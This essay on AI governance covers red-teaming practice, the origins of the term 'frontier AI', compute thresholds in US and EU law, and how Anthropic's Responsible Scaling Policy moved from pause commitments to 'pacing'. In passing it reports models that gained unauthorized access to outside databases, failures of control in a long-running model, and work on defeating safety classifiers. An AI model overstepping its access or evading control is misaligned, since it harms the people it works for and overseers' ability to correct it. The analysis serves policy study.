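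The instructions given to testers also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words of rules. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, changing the instructions but not the attacking model or its method. Instructions that named either a broad danger, such as physical harm, or one very specific harm worked better than those in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they included explicit definitions.

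They conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The attackers in the simulation were language models, so people might respond differently to the same wording. But the conclusion hardly depends on the simulation, because a team told to look for cyberattacks is unlikely to find that a chatbot encourages self-harm.

### Who decides what is harmful, and who does the work

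Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research observe that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it started from "an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusted as it went. It also consulted more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety.

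Gillespie and colleagues compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge users' posts. Those employees often underestimated the harms to women and minorities. The categories of harm are also much the same, including hate speech, harassment, self-harm and sexual content. This supports the view that product companies brought the habits of content moderation into AI safety. A broader team would help, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalized people to explain their mistreatment, often without pay, can become exploitative.

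Testers' working conditions vary widely. Company employees have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from speaking publicly about what they find. Companies increasingly send the work to outside vendors, often overseas, where labor protections are harder to enforce.

A red teamer may have to write as a racist or a sex trafficker would, then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues fear that this can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethics. They point to social media moderators who developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The comparison is a reason to study red teamers, but there is too little research to show that they suffer in the same way.

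Anthropic's experience was more encouraging. It warned its crowdworkers about disturbing material and let them choose topics within their own risk tolerance, and they reported in surveys that they enjoyed the task. But about 50 people carried out about 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, so a survey of the whole group may not reflect their experience. At DEF CON, organizers were reassured that nobody had used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help without asking for it.

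Automation would spare people some of this. People would still have to write the instructions and decide which outputs are harmful, but automation could make that work easier to overlook.

### The system around the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have kept the attacks but lost much of the critical thinking that red teaming once involved. Companies usually test a model they have already built, but Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work on a system from the first idea to its retirement, and to examine the organization and its incentives as well as the software. If a hospital were considering a chatbot to decide which patients to see first, the red team would ask whether the hospital needs AI for the job at all, and what would happen if nurses came to rely on the chatbot's advice, before testing the model itself.

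Critical review of a company's own plans is closer to what officers learned at Fort Leavenworth, and to safety engineering, than a contest to get bad answers from a model. It is also much harder to check. A regulator can ask to see the results of 1,000 attacks on a model, but would struggle to verify that executives had seriously questioned their own plans. If "red teaming" covers every kind of critical review, companies may also find it easier to say they have done it.

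Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want to tie the term more firmly to computer security by having AI red teams imitate realistic adversaries under formal rules of engagement, as security teams do. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners, see this link to security as part of the problem, because testers who assume that every threat is a hostile person will overlook harms that have no attacker. For example, researchers have found that language models match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, so a person can be harmed just by writing in their own dialect.

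Each side has a good case for the harms it has in mind. A hospital needs someone who thinks like a thief to find out whether criminals could steal patients' records through its chatbot, but it needs to compare the advice ordinary patients get to find out whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in dialect.

Red teaming can miss important facts even about deliberate misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* points out that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Reports also rarely compare the model's help with what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. A tester may get a model to describe how to culture a pathogen without learning whether a novice could follow the description or could have found it elsewhere.

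Red teaming, as companies practice it, tends to find harms that a tester can provoke in one session and a judge can recognize in the text, such as a slur, a leaked phone number or instructions for a weapon. These include present harms and possible routes to catastrophe, so the term does not clearly favor either of the two research communities. Gillespie and colleagues complain that plenty of red teaming is about "ungrounded, existential risks", but they give no figures, and the company papers of 2022 were mostly about offensive or otherwise harmful text.

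Red teaming is weakest on harms that build up slowly or depend on how institutions use a system. A teenager may withdraw from friends over months of talking to a chatbot that never sends a message a tester would flag. A hiring program may reject women more often than men while giving each woman a polite, plausible reason. Automated testing can find some patterns like the hiring one, as Perez and colleagues did when they compared how a chatbot discussed different groups across many questions. But it can't show whether managers who buy the program will ignore complaints about it.

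Some failures of control also take longer than a test session to appear, as OpenAI learned from its long-running model in 2026.

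## Where "frontier AI" came from and which models it singles out

Thorough testing takes time and money, so companies and governments have to decide which models most need it. Since 2023 many of them have singled out "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Critics often say that OpenAI coined the term and that governments using it are following the industry's agenda.

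### Who used the phrase first

Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, made that charge in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. Brigitte Nerlich then traced the phrase in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public.

Nerlich searched Nexis, a database of news articles, and found the first clear uses of "frontier AI" in 2018, quite a few in Chinese sources. In March of that year *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus, a database of academic papers, had only nine articles with the phrase. The earliest was a 2019 article on medicine by Chinese authors. All these writers seem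 to have meant only that the research was advanced.

Nerlich's search was quick, and somebody may have used the phrase earlier still. But it gives no sign that OpenAI invented it.

The meaning changed in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI by its dangers. The definition covered highly capable foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, if they could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The paper's examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control.

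OpenAI listed *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) among its own publications on July 6, which may explain Stilgoe's belief. Only four of the paper's 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth had worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. The others came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and other AI developers. But two of the three people credited in the contribution notes with the largest role, including writing and research, worked at OpenAI. The third, Markus Anderljung, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit. So OpenAI did not coin the term, though its staff had a large part in giving it a new meaning.

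Anderljung and colleagues argued that these models needed special rules because dangerous abilities could appear without warning, safeguards on a released model were unreliable, and copies could spread quickly. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and wanted safety standards, a register of developers and some means of enforcement, perhaps including licenses.

"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models to include those that *could* have dangerous abilities. It judged no model then in use dangerous enough to qualify, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be. Some of its authors would have preferred to define the frontier by general capability, so that a regulator would not have to judge how dangerous a model was before knowing whether the rules applied to it.

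### Three months in 2023

Within three weeks, four companies had put the word "frontier" in the name of an industry body. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a joint announcement with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on July 26, defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can do a wide variety of tasks. The definition no longer mentioned danger. Read literally, it also excluded every existing model, though the Forum was for companies that had deployed frontier models.

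The Frontier Model Forum has since adopted a more workable test for membership. A general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This lets in companies somewhat behind the leader, which the Forum says it intended.

The Forum's scope has narrowed in another way. In 2023 its aims included sharing knowledge about "trust and safety risks" and supporting work on climate change and cancer. It now describes its focus as risks to public safety and critical infrastructure. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum says it does not lobby, but it helps develop standards, and companies can influence rules that way without lobbying legislators.

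The British government then adopted the word "frontier". In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on September 7. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the money was to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI", while the new name reflected the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

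The taskforce's work had changed before its name did. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team had spent 11 weeks recruiting safety researchers, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it deep access to their models. The taskforce argued that a neutral body had to test models, or companies would be "marking their own homework". Its partners included a team led by Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticized how AI researchers used "alignment", and a nonprofit that would develop tests of social effects, so it didn't rely only on the companies' view of risk.

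Nerlich noticed that the government's September definition closely followed a blog post by three of the paper's authors for the Centre for the Governance of AI. By October, the government's science office, GO-Science (2023), was instead defining frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is close to the Forum's wording from July, so the industry's definition seems to have replaced the nonprofit's.

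The definitions differ most clearly over an older model. Suppose a general-purpose model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a rival then releases a better model.

| Definition | What makes a model "frontier" | Does the older model still count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | It could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety | Yes |
| OpenAI and three other companies, July 2023 | It exceeds the most advanced existing models | No |
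| GO-Science, October 2023 | It matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, later | It outperforms all others in wide use for at least 12 months | Until the better model has been in wide use for a year |

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that defining frontier models by how dangerous they are departs from the ordinary meaning of "frontier", since the definition will come to include models far behind the best. But the reason to regulate these models is that they are dangerous, and a model that can explain how to make a weapon is still dangerous after better models are released.

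### How law turned the word into a number

Developers need to know before training whether a law will apply, so legislators have mostly defined the frontier by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10²⁶ operations as an example in an appendix, without recommending it. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 12 days.

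President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure for what it called "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the order with the European Union's AI Act, which uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also add smaller models, based on their capabilities, number of users and other criteria. Biden's order, by contrast, required developers to report a general-purpose model only if it exceeded the order's own threshold.

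| Law | Term | Training compute | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023, rescinded in 2025 | Dual-use foundation model | Above 10²⁶, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None for the initial reporting duty |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ | The Commission can designate smaller models |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ | Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
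| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ | The same revenue figure for the main duties |

The Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing power used in later training as well as in the original run. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the law's compute threshold. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. Those above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a safety policy for catastrophic risks.

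SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment signed in March brought its thresholds into line with California's. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive framework by September 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted. A bipartisan draft bill reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years.

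Compute is easy to measure and hard to fake, and a developer that can afford large amounts of it can usually afford to comply with regulation. But *Legal Considerations* calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. If that continues, efficiency will double three times in four years, and a developer will be able to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which is far below California's threshold.

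Legislators have tried to cover smaller models, but removed the clauses during amendment. An early version of SB 1047, a previous Californian bill, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with a minimum training cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered models below the compute threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed those models, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, to address opponents' concerns.

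An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill covered smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce what a larger one does. The replacement text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause.

### A dangerous model below the line

Anderljung and colleagues gave a real example of a model that their definition of frontier AI left out. Researchers had told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The system did one narrow job, so it was not a foundation model, as the definition required.

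They excluded models built for purposes such as finding poisons because they thought a law aimed at that conduct should work, since the developer intends the danger or can at least foresee it. Frontier rules were for general models whose makers might not know the models were dangerous.

That reasoning is harder to apply to a model with an innocent purpose. Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model on viral genomes to help design vaccines, and the model also turns out to be good at designing more contagious viruses. Biden's order would have required a report, because 10²⁴ is ten times its threshold for biological models. But that is 1% of the threshold in California and New York, so neither state's law would apply. The EU could designate the model only if it counted as general-purpose.

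Other harms fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, whatever the size of the model. The definition covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or evading control. A frontier model could unfairly turn down a million job applicants without meeting this definition. The applicants could still use discrimination law, but the developer's "frontier" safety policy would not have to mention them.

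Later lists of dangers also left out disinformation, which was one of the four that Anderljung and colleagues listed in July 2023. Biden's executive order that October gave weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control as examples, and SB 53 has much the same list.

### Whose agenda, and whether size is a good guide

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues object that talk of "frontier AI" leaves out who controls it. They argue that the Bletchley summit gave too much time to unforeseen capabilities and pre-release testing, and too little to who decides which systems get built and who benefits. The day before the summit, people who shared this concern held a fringe event on subjects such as policing, workers' rights and the climate. Much of the AI used in policing or job interviews is far less advanced than frontier models, but it still harms the people it misjudges.

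The word "frontier" is also flattering. Nerlich notes that it ordinarily suggests pioneering work, so a company that accepts the label admits to being dangerous while also advertising that it leads the field. The label does not cover a firm that sells crude software to landlords, so that firm gets neither the scrutiny nor the prestige.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged some of this, warning that rules based on private companies' expertise could favor industry and that licenses could concentrate power in the companies that held them. The state laws give little support to the fear that large developers would use regulation to burden small rivals, because the laws' heaviest duties fall only on large developers. Industry's influence is easier to see in the choice of risks, since the companies, the taskforce and the summit all concentrated on what the newest models might do.

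Defenders reply that rules should start with the few developers whose models could do the most damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to do this while sparing smaller companies. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to complement urgent work on the harms of existing AI. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) agrees that discrimination, deepfakes and scams need their own laws, and cites the federal Take It Down Act, which criminalizes distributing intimate images without consent.

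The dangers are also less hypothetical than when Stilgoe called them mostly imaginary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. This is a good reason to regulate the most capable models first, but a weaker one for treating compute as the measure of danger. The Californian legislature conceded this in SB 53, writing that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

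The case for starting with a few developers also depends on only a few meeting the definition. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, writes that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10²⁶. The projection for 2030 is 239 models above 10²⁶, many of which will no longer be near the frontier. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

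## What "responsible scaling" promised and how the promise changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and AI companies began writing safety policies of the kind California's SB 53 later required. In an RSP, a developer promises stronger protective measures for more capable models. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable with more computing power or better algorithms. In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic also promised to stop scaling if its protections fell behind. In February 2026, the company made that promise depend largely on its competitors.

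### A nonprofit's idea and a company's policy

The idea came from ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the approach when it announced its policy. In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) named Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment had been influential, as one of the people developing it. ARC Evals published its own explanation on September 26, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect.

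Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2 because it could sometimes give information useful for a biological weapon, but too unreliably to be much help. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone.

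Each level came with two sets of protections. Anthropic had to have "containment measures" in place before it trained a model of that level, mainly to prevent theft of the weights, and "deployment measures" before anyone used the model. At ASL-3, world-class experts would have to attack the model and fail to get serious help in causing a catastrophe. Making release depend on red teaming was a real change, since no company had withheld a model in the exercises Feffer and colleagues examined.

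Anthropic also had to detect when a model was approaching a dangerous level. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as computing power. It wanted its tests to give a warning when the dangerous level was still about six times the model's effective compute, and it planned to run them every time effective compute grew fourfold. Suppose the dangerous level is 600 units, so the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, the tests give no warning at 99 units and are next run at 396, which is late but still well short of 600.

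If a warning came before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It would resume only after defining the next safety level and putting the containment measures in place, unless it found that the test had been too cautious. It promised to plan its finances so it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

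All this applied only to what Anthropic called "the more extreme end" of AI's risks, which it defined as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Anthropic left misinformation, bias and privacy to its other work. It also left out harm from broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, though it considered such harm important.

Anthropic still counted work on bias and misinformation as part of the field, describing it as "other areas of AI safety". But it promised to pause only for catastrophic risks, so no amount of bias in a model could trigger a pause.

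### The quarrel over the name

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and James Payor, an alignment researcher, objected that the term "responsible scaling policy" presumes scaling can be responsible and should continue. Critics offered "conditional pause commitments" instead. Both names fit the same document, but "responsible scaling" will probably lead readers to expect the company to keep building, while "conditional pause" is more likely to make them ask what the condition is.

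Anthropic's own statements support the objection. The company wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models but to make their use safe. In its announcement, Anthropic presented solving safety problems as a way to "unlock further scaling" and assured customers that the policy would not disrupt its products. The word "responsible" has the same drawback here as in "responsible AI", because it praises the developer before anyone has checked the developer's conduct.

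Defenders replied that the content mattered more than the name. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in October 2023 that RSPs were "pauses done right", because they stated in advance when a company should stop and what it would have to do before starting again. Outsiders can hold a company to written conditions more easily than to a general promise to be careful, which it can always claim to have kept.

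There is some evidence for this defense. After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses, which it still lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The three-day delay could be called a lapse only because the policy had set a three-month interval.

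Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing made the testing worse. In March 2025 it also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below, saying that dangerous abilities did not fall neatly into levels. Both explanations are reasonable, but the changes show that the company could change the conditions and that outsiders could only compare the versions and complain.

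### The form spreads under other names

Other organizations adopted the form of the policy, mostly under different names. In October 2023 the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to good practice for developers that listed "responsible capability scaling" first. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. "Preparedness", a word from disaster planning, suggests that dangerous abilities will arrive and the company should be ready for them. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas, and promised to release only those that scored medium or below with protections in place.

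Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which used "critical capability levels" instead of safety levels. When Anthropic (2026) explained the third version of its own policy, it counted these two frameworks among the policy's successes. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework and set thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This promise was a conditional pause, though the name of the commitments mentioned only safety.

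Lawmakers then settled on "framework". SB 53 calls the required document a "frontier AI framework", and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls it a "safety and security framework". A framework can include a promise to stop, but it can also only describe how a company makes decisions. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but not to promise a pause, which may give their lawyers a reason to keep their promises modest. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the RSP as voluntary.

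The policies also came to cover much the same risks. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, but the company removed it in April 2025. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out because it did not think it understood the problem well enough. American rules for frontier models had also stopped listing disinformation as a danger.

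### What happened to the pause

Anthropic's policy has changed most in what the company must do if its protections aren't ready.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for stronger protections | A model comes close to the next safety level | A model passes a capability threshold, or Anthropic can't show that it hasn't | Anthropic judges that a model has passed a threshold |
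| If protections aren't ready | Pause training until they are | Use interim measures; if those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and don't train equally capable ones | Report the gap; a delay is compulsory only in two situations involving competitors |
| How competitors' conduct matters | It doesn't, except in an extreme emergency | It may justify weaker requirements | It largely determines whether Anthropic has to delay |

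In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe without adequate protections. But it could now avoid stopping if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approved interim measures that gave the same level of assurance and were quicker to introduce. For example, the company might block a model's answers on a dangerous subject. Anthropic expected it would rarely need anything stronger.

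Another footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections and put the world at serious risk, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. In 2023 the company had taken nearly the opposite position, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025.

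Version 2.2 also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with standing access to the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It put ASL-3 protections into effect the same month. The argument may be right, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it.

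Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. Under them, developers should make a strong argument, for each dangerous ability, that their models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

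Anthropic must still delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, one that could greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither rule applies when a close rival has poor protections, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

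### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and better models were available by the time such studies finished.

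The company had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing a RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights. RAND had concluded that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

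These problems led to what Anthropic called a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic also pointed out that it could have kept its old promise in name by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It deserves some credit for openly saying instead that it couldn't keep the promise.

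The argument from competition has a serious weakness, because every developer can make it. If each company continues because the others would, they may all take risks that none of them would have chosen alone. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before keeping it could do harm, but also before anyone could learn whether other companies would follow if one paused.

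The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which version 2.2 was partly meant to satisfy. The signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and that promise had no exception for competition. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so Anthropic could claim that it has not crossed one.

Version 3.0 kept some firm commitments. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections, already in use by then, include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. The new version also introduced "Risk Reports" every three to six months, outside review of some of them, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals. If a decision relies heavily on the argument that others are just as dangerous, the company's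 board and an independent trust must approve it.

The roadmap's goals are not binding, but they can be specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal with a deadline of January 1, 2027. The company wanted an internal method for defeating its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays people who find weaknesses. Anthropic, which judged the result itself, reported that it had met the goal on October 6, 2026.

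The range of risks changed as well. Version 1.0 listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the main forms of misuse. Version 3.0 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also replaced its figures for deaths and damage with a more general definition of catastrophic risk, with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples.

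### Four revisions and a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. After some readers asked whether version 3.0 left the company free to pause when the policy did not require it, Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it did. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations, a promise that does not require it to pause.

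Version 3.4 also narrowed access to complete Risk Reports, which all regular staff had been able to read. Anthropic now has to show them to only 200 employees, and the rest get a version with a few omissions. The company said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely as it grew.

Two of the four revisions, versions 3.1 and 3.4, changed the threshold for automated research. Under the latest wording, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because AI was doing the research, and seemed likely to speed up further. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, progress at double speed would fit two years' growth into one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

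On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the statement in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's share sale. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its existing models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

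Five days earlier, METR, an outside evaluator, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. METR could dispute whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold only because Anthropic had written one down, which supports the defenders of RSPs. But the closeness of the 1.97 estimate to the threshold of 2 also supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous.

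Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to research on security, detailed records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and published reports with outside review. It doesn't have to pause unless one of the two competitive situations applies. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that a model able to give AI research a massive boost would belong at ASL-4, and it would have had to stop training until it defined that level and put the containment measures in place. Version 2.2 would have required, at a minimum, security strong enough to keep out state spies. The consequences of a warning had changed a great deal, although the comparison isn't exact, because the older versions concerned what a single model could do and Anthropic now relied partly on models it had yet to build.

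### From pausing to pacing

By then the companies had begun to use another word, "pace." On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not commit the signatories' employers to slowing down.

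Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the word in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models so that protections could keep up, though he added that "Progress will still seem fast". Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies had backed the call within days. In October, Anthropic announced that it would produce a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company was treating the speed of research separately from the protections for each model.

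In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explicitly rejected the older word, "pause". He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology would bring great benefits. He believed that AI could be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

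The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, also reports that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is a pause in scaling, but it ends on a set date rather than when a safety condition is met. The press also kept using the older word "pause". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

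Critics thought the proposals too weak. Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he wanted the driver to stop. In September he described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After the second essay, he changed the lower figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

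In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group, Lifland (2026) argued that the United States should instead pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thought that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. His main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time the work needs. Pacing at home might work if two more years would be enough, but only an agreement between countries could provide ten.

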